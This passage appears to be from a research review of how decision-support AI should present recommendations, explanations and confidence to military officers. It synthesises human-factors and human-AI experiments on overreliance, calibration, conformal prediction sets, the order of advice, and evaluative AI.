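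A transparent display usually gives people both a recommendation and extra information, so it is hard to tell which one helped. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately. People made faster and more accurate decisions with a recommendation than without one. More information also made decisions faster and lowered workload, but it improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it.

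The researchers had predicted the opposite, that extra information would be most useful to people who had to decide unaided. Those people did appear to study the information more closely, but it did not improve their choices. This may be because a recommendation gives people a specific claim to check, so they know which facts to look at. If so, reasons are useful mainly for testing an answer, and a commander gains little from well-organised facts without a recommendation. But the participants were choosing the better of two vehicles on one map, and a commander may have to notice an option that isn't on the screen.

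### Explanations of machine-learning advice

In the experiments on unmanned vehicles, the researchers wrote the software's reasons in advance, usually citing factors such as speed, fuel or fog. A machine-learning model learns statistical patterns from examples and doesn't provide such clear reasons. A common way to explain one of its answers is to highlight the words or parts of an image that influenced it most.

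In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested such explanations on people who were judging whether reviews were favourable and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. They chose AI models that were about as accurate as the participants. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

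If a model misreads an ironic review as positive, the words of praise it highlights will still look convincing, because they do appear in the review and look like good evidence that the reviewer was pleased. Software that mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher could mislead an analyst in the same way by highlighting the long shape on the back, where a launcher would be.

In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI if they make mistakes easy to spot. Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In a large maze, checking the AI's answer unaided meant tracing the whole route. When the AI also drew its route, mistakes showed up as a line through a wall, and people accepted fewer wrong answers. In small mazes the drawing made little difference, because people could easily find the way themselves. People also relied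 less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. On this view, someone who accepts a wrong answer accompanied by a long explanation may be reasonably saving effort rather than being gullible. After reviewing earlier studies, Fok and Weld similarly argued in 2023 that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

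The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person and an AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

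That comparison is a stricter test than it may sound. The combinations performed considerably better, by 0.64 standard deviations, than people working alone. A commander who has to approve each strike cannot hand the decision to the software even when it is more accurate, so the comparison with unaided people is often more relevant to her. The first comparison still shows that people tend not to use some of the information the AI could have given them.

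Newer research is mostly about what to show and when. Guo and colleagues, for example, studied highlighted features, and Giacchetta and colleagues studied selective help. Explanations are still risky, because Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that those written by a language model made people rely more on its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

### Why the two sets of findings seem to disagree

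The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because human-factors researchers have also seen people agree too readily with machines. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites experiments in which transparency did not help, or made people less accurate by biasing them towards the machine's advice. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the experiments were designed.

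The studies differ most in whether people knew something the machine did not. Mercado and colleagues' students had the intelligence report that the software lacked, so a list of its reasons let them see what it had left out. Bansal's participants read the same review as the AI, and the highlights added little to what they could already see. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same division in their pooled results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse.

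Mercado and colleagues designed their experiment so that the software made errors that people could discover. The software was right in 63% of missions, and students who saw everything judged it correctly in 86% of them. A commander can be in a similar position if he has information that never reached the software, such as news telephoned from a neighbouring unit. If he sees only what the software saw, he is closer to Bansal's participants.

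Researchers also measured success in different ways. Most transparency studies compare a full display with a sparse one and count the full display as a success if people do better with it. They seldom test whether the software would have done better alone. Some measure only situation awareness, but an operator can correctly describe why a robot took cover and still send it to the wrong place next. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a display that helped people a great deal could count as a failure if they still did worse than the AI alone.

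The effort of checking a reason explains more of the difference. In the vehicle experiments, the facts needed to check it were usually on the same screen. Someone who reads that one drone is faster can look at the map and see whether speed matters for this mission. An analyst told that a vehicle "matches known launchers" may have to open an archive or ask for another picture to find out whether the match is meaningful.

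Expertise could improve or worsen the results. An experienced analyst needs less time to notice that a highlighted shape is the wrong length. But she also knows of many cases in which the software was right, and may stop checking. The navigators' results show that professionals can benefit from seeing a system's reasoning, but these experiments include too few professionals to show which effect is stronger. Experts may also need a different sort of explanation from beginners. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) found that explanations which described the situation helped people more than explanations which told them what to do. This fits how Klein's fire commanders worked out what to do from the situation.

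The largest gap in the evidence for military use is how well people judge under time pressure. When people can take as long as they like, finding that reasons don't slow their responses shows only that they chose not to spend longer, not how well they would judge with five seconds to view the screen. Bhaskara called in 2017 for research into whether time pressure or extra work would weaken the benefits of transparency. Wright and colleagues did give people other tasks to do at the same time, and a short reason still helped while a longer one did not. This somewhat supports showing one reason first and keeping the rest a click away.

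For the launcher, the most useful reason is one the officer can check without leaving the screen. With a trained eye, he could compare a close-up of the supposed launch rails with a picture of real ones in a second or two. A short list of information the software did not use, such as this morning's patrol report, would let him add what he knows, as Mercado's students did. An explanation such as "Matches known launchers, 14 features" would probably reassure him more than it would help him judge the recommendation.

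Even an easy check of the software's reason may not show whether its conclusion is right. A good decoy also has launch rails, so an analyst who finds them in the close-up has confirmed the software's reason but learned almost nothing about whether the launcher is real. A thermal image might show that the launcher's engine has never been warm, but someone has to take that image, and a better explanation of the first picture does not shorten the wait.

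## How should a system say how sure it is?

Decision-support software can give a confidence figure with a recommendation, as well as reasons. Experiments on showing confidence or uncertainty have had mixed results. Students in Mercado's experiment rejected more wrong plans when the display noted what was uncertain, but in one of the Western Australian experiments a stated confidence level did not make people more accurate. A label such as "launcher, 93%" can also mean several things, and an officer who guesses the wrong meaning may trust it far too much.

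### What "93%" can mean

The figure is usually the model's score for this case. An image classifier calculates a number for each of its labels and converts the numbers into shares that add up to 100%. A classifier trained on pictures of launchers, fuel tankers and timber lorries might give a picture 93% for launcher, 5% for tanker and 2% for lorry. The score reflects how much more the picture resembles one group of training examples than the others. This classifier has no label for a school bus, so it would divide 100% among the same three labels if given a picture of one, and "launcher" could still get 93%.

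An officer may instead take the figure to be the software's measured record, which is the share of its past labels that proved right in similar conditions. If analysts checked 60 launcher labels from drone pictures taken in fog against what was really there and found 41 correct, the record for fog is 68%. That figure describes the 60 labels as a group, so it can't show whether the vehicle now on the screen is easy or hard to identify.

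Neither the score nor the record includes a warning that present conditions differ from the training and test data, such as "never tested in snow". The warning contains no probability, but it means that the two figures may not apply.

The software may give a score of 93% when it identifies a vehicle as a launcher in falling snow, even though it has been right only 68% of the time in fog and nobody has tested it in snow. A designer who displays only the score, or combines all this information into one figure, hides the reason for doubt, as happened when Petrov's satellite system gave a false alarm its highest reliability rating.

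The wording of a confidence estimate can make its meaning clearer. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare two messages about political unrest. One gives a 90% chance of an uprising. The other reports that unrest followed within a set number of weeks in 90% of cases where three named indicators appeared. They prefer the second because it describes past cases instead of making a firm prediction. It also lets an officer check whether the indicators are present and whether the past cases resemble this one.

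The second message would be better if it also gave the number of cases. If 27 of 30 past labels were right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. If 900 of 1,000 were right, the range is about 88% to 92%. Both records come to 90%, but "27 of 30" shows how little evidence there is and takes no longer to read than "90%". Military records will often be short because, as Probasco and colleagues point out, an enemy tries to hide his most valuable and rarest equipment.

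### When "80%" is right 80% of the time

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. To test this, analysts group past labels by their stated confidence and count the correct ones in each group. The invented results below illustrate this test for software that its developers calibrated on desert pictures. Each percentage is based on 100 labels.

| Stated confidence | Correct in the desert | Correct in the forest |
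|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 45% |
| 80% | 79% | 58% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% |

In the desert, an officer can take the stated figures at face value. In the forest, they are too high by 15, 22 and 25 percentage points, an average of about 21. Computer scientists call this average gap the expected calibration error. When the groups differ in size, they give larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of labels in the group × gap between stated and actual accuracy)

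The forest figures are still of some use, because labels with higher scores are right more often. An analyst who can't check every label in time could start with the highest or lowest scores, depending on the purpose. But a commander who requires 90% certainty before a strike would wrongly accept a label scored 95%, when such labels are right only 70% of the time.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, flags were right 89% of the time on the forest track and 27% on the main road. Software that attached "89%" to every flag would be calibrated on the track but far too confident on the main road.

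A commander needs probabilities that are calibrated and that also differ between launchers and lorries. On the track, where 30% of vehicles are launchers, a program could give every vehicle a 30% chance of being a launcher without using the pictures. It would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone choose between two vehicles.

In 2017 Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues found that modern neural networks tended to give confidence scores that were too high, and that a simple correction removed much of the error. Developers divide the classifier's raw numbers by a constant before converting them into shares, which brings the shares closer together without changing which label ranks first. They choose the constant by testing it on labelled examples kept out of training.

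The less those examples resemble conditions in the field, the less reliable the correction is. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that calibration worsened as they added more blur, noise and other distortions to test images, even for models corrected in this way on clean images. Records also become less reliable with age, so each needs a date as well as a count. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), an Alan Turing Institute study for British intelligence bodies, cites research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases.

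### Warnings of unfamiliar conditions

Probasco and colleagues note that people can't always see when software has begun to fail in a new setting. They give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If its developers trained it on Houston, it might do poorly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The same could happen to a launcher detector moved from desert to forest.

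Software can look for unfamiliar inputs in several ways. It can measure how far a new image lies from the training images in the model's internal representation, which places similar images close together. It can also run several separately trained models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. In a simpler method that uses no machine learning, the developers list the sensors, regions, seasons and weather in which they tested the software, and the display shows a warning when the present conditions are not on the list.

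The list is easier for an officer to understand and challenge, but it covers only differences somebody thought to record. The statistical methods can detect some unforeseen differences, though they may not show what has changed. Neither defends well against decoys, which an enemy builds to look familiar. A convincing inflatable launcher in ordinary daylight could pass every test for unfamiliarity and also get a high score.

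Research on aircraft icing shows why the warning matters. Sarter tested a status display, which described the icing to pilots, and a command display, which told them what to do. Both helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. The harm was especially large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. In targeting, unfamiliar conditions can make the software less reliable and also leave the officer less able to notice the problem.

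A warning such as "no tests in snow" is more useful than "reduced reliability" because it specifies how current conditions differ from test conditions, so the officer can judge whether the difference matters. Snow may hide a vehicle's outline from a camera but leave its radio signals unaffected.

### The West Point experiment

Few experiments have tested how military people respond to descriptions of an AI system's reliability. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were taking a compulsory international relations course and received a little course credit for participating. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in a larger 2022 survey.

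Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five were easier. In some of the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden and nobody could be certain of the answer.

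In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In the rest, about one round in nine, they received no recommendation and could not change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" and others as "still undergoing testing". They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

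| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed their answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

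The description of the testing almost doubled how often cadets changed their answers, but whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to them. The description did not affect the young, university-educated members of the public. But in the full 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, people were more likely to change their answers when the adviser was well tested, so the response is not limited to soldiers.

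Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as better-calibrated trust, but the design supports a narrower conclusion. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so an adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right than one described as still under test. Cadets who gave the well-tested adviser more weight were responding sensibly to what they had read, but doing so could not make them more accurate in this experiment. The result shows that a few words about testing can change what officers do, so a misleading description could do real damage.

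The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is stronger evidence. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The estimated rates were then 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled.

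The figures of about 45% for rejecting correct advice need more caution. Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not change an answer after correct advice as rejecting it, which seems to include people whose first answer was already correct. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 of 516 rounds. If the AI was correct in about half of those rounds, as the random assignment implies, 229 would be almost nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. In most of those 229 rounds, the cadet probably agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The figures therefore don't show that people reject nearly half of good advice, or that they are more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

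The paper also gives two different sets of overall rates at which people changed their answers, and doesn't explain the difference. The rates are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in the text, but 14% and 23% in the summary tables. Cadets changed their answers less often in both sets.

The two groups also differed in skill. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public's data were also collected three years before the cadets', and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is fair for the identification itself, but people's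 willingness to follow an AI's advice may well have changed. The cadets' training could also explain the gap, but the experiment did not test this.

Cadets are also imperfect stand-ins for commanders. They were about 23, and nobody would die if they answered wrongly. They judged one aircraft at a time in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, with no radio traffic or superior pressing them for an answer. Experience could change the results in either direction, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid- and late-career officers.

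### Confidence that changes with the case

The West Point descriptions gave a general account of each adviser's testing. A display can instead show confidence that rises and falls with the situation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared the two methods with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a neural network that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other 15 saw the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

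Pilots with the updated display stalled significantly less often because of ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. These results are encouraging for military use because the participants were professionals handling a dangerous situation under time pressure. An officer could benefit similarly from seeing confidence in a "hostile" label fall from 90% to 60% as an aircraft approaches. But the displayed confidence has to match the system's real accuracy, or the display would only make pilots change their minds at the wrong moments.

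A closer military case is a device on a soldier's rifle that signals a transponder on another soldier's helmet. If the transponder replies, the device identifies a friend. Otherwise it answers "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. In 2009 the Canadian researchers Wang, Jamieson and Hollands reported an experiment in which 24 people used a simulated version whose reliability varied. The word "unknown" alone did not indicate how often such a target was a friend. The researchers told half the participants how reliable the device was, and those people adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately than the rest.

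In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) summarises three Canadian experiments on trust in combat identification devices. People's trust did not necessarily match the device's reliability, but it still guided how they used the device. In the third experiment, people distinguished targets better when the display showed reliability as a graphic that visibly degraded. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the identification instead of showing them separately. Neither a soldier aiming a rifle nor an officer following ten contacts has much time to look from one to the other.

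Newer studies have found that appropriate trust does not always produce better decisions. In 2020 Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict others' incomes with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence made people follow the AI more when it was likely to be right, but their final predictions were no more accurate. The participants had no extra knowledge to use when the AI was unsure. An officer can learn from a confidence display when to doubt a label and still not know the right one, so a low figure is most useful if he can consult another sensor or a person who knows the area.

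Users find it hard to tell when an AI's confidence figures are wrong. In 2024 Li and colleagues found that people relied too much on an AI that overstated its confidence and too little on one that understated it. Information that helped people notice the miscalibration reduced their overreliance, but it also made them distrust the AI and reject good advice. It is therefore better to correct the figures before displaying them than to warn users that they tend to be wrong.

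People may also need prompting to change their level of trust. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people have to adjust their trust whenever a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested one such prompt with people inspecting roads through a simulated drone. Their software tracked how people used its automatic inspection and gave a signal when they seemed to trust it too much or too little. People who received the signal adjusted their trust better than those who did not. Such a prompt takes up less attention because it appears only when needed, but the software needs an accurate enough estimate of its own reliability to detect when the user's level of trust is wrong.

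### Numbers, words, colours and sets

A number is short, and an officer can compare it directly with an action threshold, but it can look more exact than the evidence behind it. A test on 60 pictures can't support a figure as precise as "87.3%", so "about 85%" or "52 of 60" would be less misleading.

Words avoid false precision, but people interpret them differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. British intelligence staff now use an agreed scale, the Probability Yardstick.

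| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Readers don't always follow such a scale. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported that people in 24 countries interpreted the probability words in UN climate reports closer to their intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside each word. "Likely (55–75%)" takes almost no extra time to read. The range may still be too wide for a particular decision. A commander with an action threshold of 70% can't tell from "likely" whether the probability for a target is above it.

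In the Alan Turing Institute's study, Hughes and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mainly analysts and other officials. They then gave 16 senior British officials an invented crisis over election security, with assessments based on the output of a fictitious AI classifier. The officials were more sceptical of the AI's findings than they usually would be of other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could understand.

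The participants' technical knowledge varied greatly. Some asked how the developers had trained and tested the model, and they came to dominate the discussion. One of the others "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a plain assessment that anyone can read, with technical details such as error rates available on request and an optional expert briefing before an important meeting.

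Hughes and colleagues also propose that analysts reduce a model's many test results to two measures, its accuracy and its consistency over time, and combine these into one rating of statistical confidence. The rating would help the analyst choose a term from the Yardstick. This suits a minister, who relies on an analyst to have weighed the details, better than an officer at a screen. A single rating, like an average accuracy, doesn't show how the model performs in the weather the officer can see. The study excluded tactical and operational decisions and did not test formats against each other.

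Colours are faster to take in than words, and an officer can spot one red mark among many green ones without reading. But a colour category hides the difference between cases just inside its limits and cases well inside them. The designer also sets those limits, so if everything above 80% is green, green will look like permission to a commander who needs 90%. Colours also already have meanings on military maps. NATO's standard symbols use blue for friends, red for enemies, green for neutrals and yellow for unknowns, so a green mark for high confidence on a red enemy symbol could cause confusion. About one man in twelve of northern European descent has trouble distinguishing some colours, usually red and green. The degrading graphic in the Canadian experiment suggests a safer choice, such as a symbol whose outline breaks up as confidence falls.

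A system can also give a set of possible answers, such as "launcher or timber lorry". A method called conformal prediction builds the set so that it contains the correct answer about 90% of the time. The developers take several hundred labelled pictures that they did not use in training and record the score the model gave to the correct label in each. They then find the cut-off that 90% of those scores reach. If the cut-off is 8%, and a new picture scores 88% for launcher, 10% for timber lorry and 2% for tanker, the display shows the first two. The set usually contains one label when the picture is clear and several when it is ambiguous. The 90% figure holds over many pictures, provided they come from the same conditions as the labelled ones.

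A set can show the officer an alternative explanation, which a single label with a percentage does not. In 2024, Cresswell and colleagues found that people classified more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same overall reliability. In another 2024 experiment, Dongping Zhang and colleagues had people label images. For easy images, conformal sets were no better than showing the model's top answer or its top few answers, and were sometimes worse. They helped most with images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small.

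The 90% guarantee is an average over all pictures, and it no longer holds when conditions change or an enemy introduces decoys. A set also doesn't show how likely each label is, and "launcher or school bus" calls for a very different decision if the bus is very unlikely than if the two are equally likely. Adding the record and the warning would supply some of the missing information: "Launcher or timber lorry. In fog, 41 of 60 launcher labels were right. No tests with this camera." An officer could read that in about five seconds, but nobody appears to have tested this combination on officers under time pressure.

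## Should the officer see the evidence or the machine's answer first?

Cadets in the West Point experiment had to identify each aircraft themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. An analyst using Maven sees the software's answer first, as a yellow box around the vehicle in the picture she is about to check. The order matters because people tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Designers can choose from four sequences, and each makes different mistakes more likely.

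| Sequence | What happens with the launcher under the trees | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation at once | The picture appears with the label "launcher" | Accepting a wrong label |
| Own judgement first | The officer enters "launcher", "lorry" or "unsure", then sees the label | Clinging to a wrong first answer |
| Recommendation on request or after a delay | The label appears when the officer presses a button, or some seconds later | Deciding before the label appears |
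| Evidence without a recommendation | The screen lists what points towards a launcher and what points away | Giving the evidence the wrong weight |

### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared the first three sequences. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

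Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. The rest had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion. Researchers call these last three designs cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a quick judgement.

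| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Button, own answer first, or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong pick | – | 64% | 48% |

On the meals that the AI misjudged, about half of the people working without it got the right answer, compared with one in twelve of those who saw its wrong suggestion at once. With the forcing designs, more people got these meals right, though still fewer than without the AI. The designs did not differ significantly from one another in the experiment, so a button may work about as well as a 30-second wait.

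Forcing people to think did not improve their results overall, because they also made less use of good suggestions. The published figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw its suggestion at once, and in about 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing therefore loses about 5 percentage points when the AI is right, but it gains 19 when the AI is wrong. The gains and losses balance if the AI is right in about 79% of cases. With a more accurate AI, showing the suggestion at once would give more right answers.

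This break-even point treats all mistakes as equally bad. A commander who considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed launcher would multiply the gain by nine, moving the break-even point to about 97%. The figures are rough and come from a task about food, and the five-point loss could be partly chance. Still, they show why a sequence that suits a sorting task may be wrong for approving strikes.

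With either sequence, participants picked the right ingredient for fewer than the 75% of meals they would have got right by accepting every AI suggestion. Their opinions were also a poor guide to how well the designs worked. They rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

### When time is short

The people judging meals were under no time pressure, so Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested its effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their main experiment, 316 online participants spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one worth half a point 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the participants saw timers with a suggested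 limit of 60 seconds for each puzzle, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if they had answered before seeing the advice, but there was no penalty for taking longer.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed wrong or inferior advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| No timer, advice at once | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |
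| Timer, advice at once | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, the two sequences did not differ significantly. With timers, people who saw the advice at once were 14 seconds faster and followed bad advice more often, but scored about the same. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that immediate advice gives the better trade-off between accuracy and time when people are in a hurry.

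Whether a commander should agree depends on what the saved time is for. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice at once finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns 22 points, while someone who answers first finishes 22 and earns 17. The faster person also loses about 8 points to mistakes, and the slower one loses 5. A headquarters that counts decisions per hour would prefer to show the advice at once, although this produces more bad decisions as well as more good ones.

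Some participants followed bad advice much more than others throughout the session. In an exploratory analysis of people who received a mixture of sequences under time pressure, these heavy followers scored 55% on hard puzzles with immediate advice and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about as well either way and were faster with immediate advice. Software could therefore require a first answer only from heavy followers. But to identify them, it would need many cases with known answers, which exercises can supply more easily than combat.

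In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same researchers switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was switched off. If officers do the same, a staff trained to approve targets in seconds may not slow down when it has an hour.

The effect of time pressure also depends on the stage of the decision at which it occurs. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time people had to form their own answer and the time they had to consider the AI's. Giving people less time to form their own answer had different effects in the two tasks tested, spatial reasoning and estimating how many objects were in a picture. Giving them more time to consider the AI's answer made them more likely to follow it, though they generally stuck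 to their first answers.

A 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Participants saw the AI's prediction first and had between 10 and 25 seconds to decide, and those with more time were more likely to move away from wrong predictions. In both studies, people in a hurry kept whichever answer came first. An officer with 20 seconds who spends 18 forming her own view will probably ignore the recommendation, even if it is good.

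### Experts

Most of this research concerns novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, and 20 of them used novices. Attempts to improve people's reliance helped in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

The experiment most like a commander's situation was in emergency medicine. For *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues recruited 35 clinicians who treat badly injured patients. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. Their decisions included whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In each case, they heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds, and a countdown then gave them 30 more. Some cases had no AI. In others, a display gathered the findings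 as the speaker gave them. In the rest, the same display added a recommendation at the end of the report, and a quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the display and recommendation as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The display alone was not significantly better than no AI or significantly worse than the display with the recommendation. Neither version slowed the clinicians.

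It is hard to say how much the recommendation itself contributed. In a third of the decisions assigned one, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Advice that arrives late changes few experts' answers, whether the advice is right or wrong. In another 203 decisions, clinicians saw a correct recommendation, but they switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 and kept a wrong answer they had already chosen in 51. Of the 71 wrong recommendations that clinicians saw, only two led someone to abandon a right answer.

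Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's took no longer than those who saw the AI's at once, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the machine is better than the person, this lower agreement amounts to algorithm aversion, and asking for a first answer can make the final decision worse.

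Experts can also find bad advice more convincing when it matches their own mistaken judgement. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. The experts moved closer to the AI's estimate when it resembled their own earlier mistake. A timer made them rely on the AI more overall but weakened this pattern, which the researchers had not expected. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of doctors assessing ear infections, in which almost none changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it. Similarly, if an officer and a classifier both mistake a decoy for a launcher, their agreement may make the officer overconfident.

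There is almost no evidence on which order works better when the deadline is a few seconds. The West Point experiment had deadlines that short, but every cadet answered before seeing the advice, so it cannot show whether they would have done better seeing it from the start.

### Evidence with no answer attached

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed that software need not recommend anything. Under his approach, called evaluative AI, the software may rule out unlikely explanations or suggest new ones, but the user decides which to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. An officer who suspected that an object was a timber lorry could ask which evidence fits that idea and which doesn't. The TADMUS panel offered a similar list of evidence, but alongside a label. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the usual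 approach as "recommend and defend", and warns that it can push people into accepting or rejecting an answer outright.

Miller and others then built a version, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, describe. It scores each feature by how much more common it is when a hypothesis is true than when it is false:

weight of evidence = log (chance of the feature if the hypothesis is true / chance of the feature if it is false)

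Positive weights support the hypothesis and negative ones count against it. In the launcher example, the drone crew are ten times as likely to confirm a launcher when the vehicle is one as when it isn't. A confirmation therefore has a weight of +1 in base-10 logarithms and multiplies the odds of a launcher by ten on any road. The weight leaves out the base rate, so the screen needs to show that too.

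Le and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than the other two. Their answers matched the AI's wrong predictions less often than the first group's did, but also matched its correct predictions slightly less often. They paid more attention to the evidence than to their own background knowledge, which has both advantages and drawbacks for an officer, whose main contribution may be knowledge the machine lacks.

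*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), a second test, was less favourable. It added a group with no AI and another that received both recommendations and evidence, and it showed evidence only when participants asked for it. Performance did not improve significantly, and participants made little use of the evidence. Whether evidence appears by default may therefore matter as much as whether a recommendation does, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

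Computer security seems a good place to try the idea, because analysts sort through many alerts, most of which may be harmless. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns which kinds of information helped analysts with earlier alerts and suggests them for a new one. The assistant then shows the evidence for and against each type of attack without naming a likely one. In a trial with 13 people, it raised accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%.

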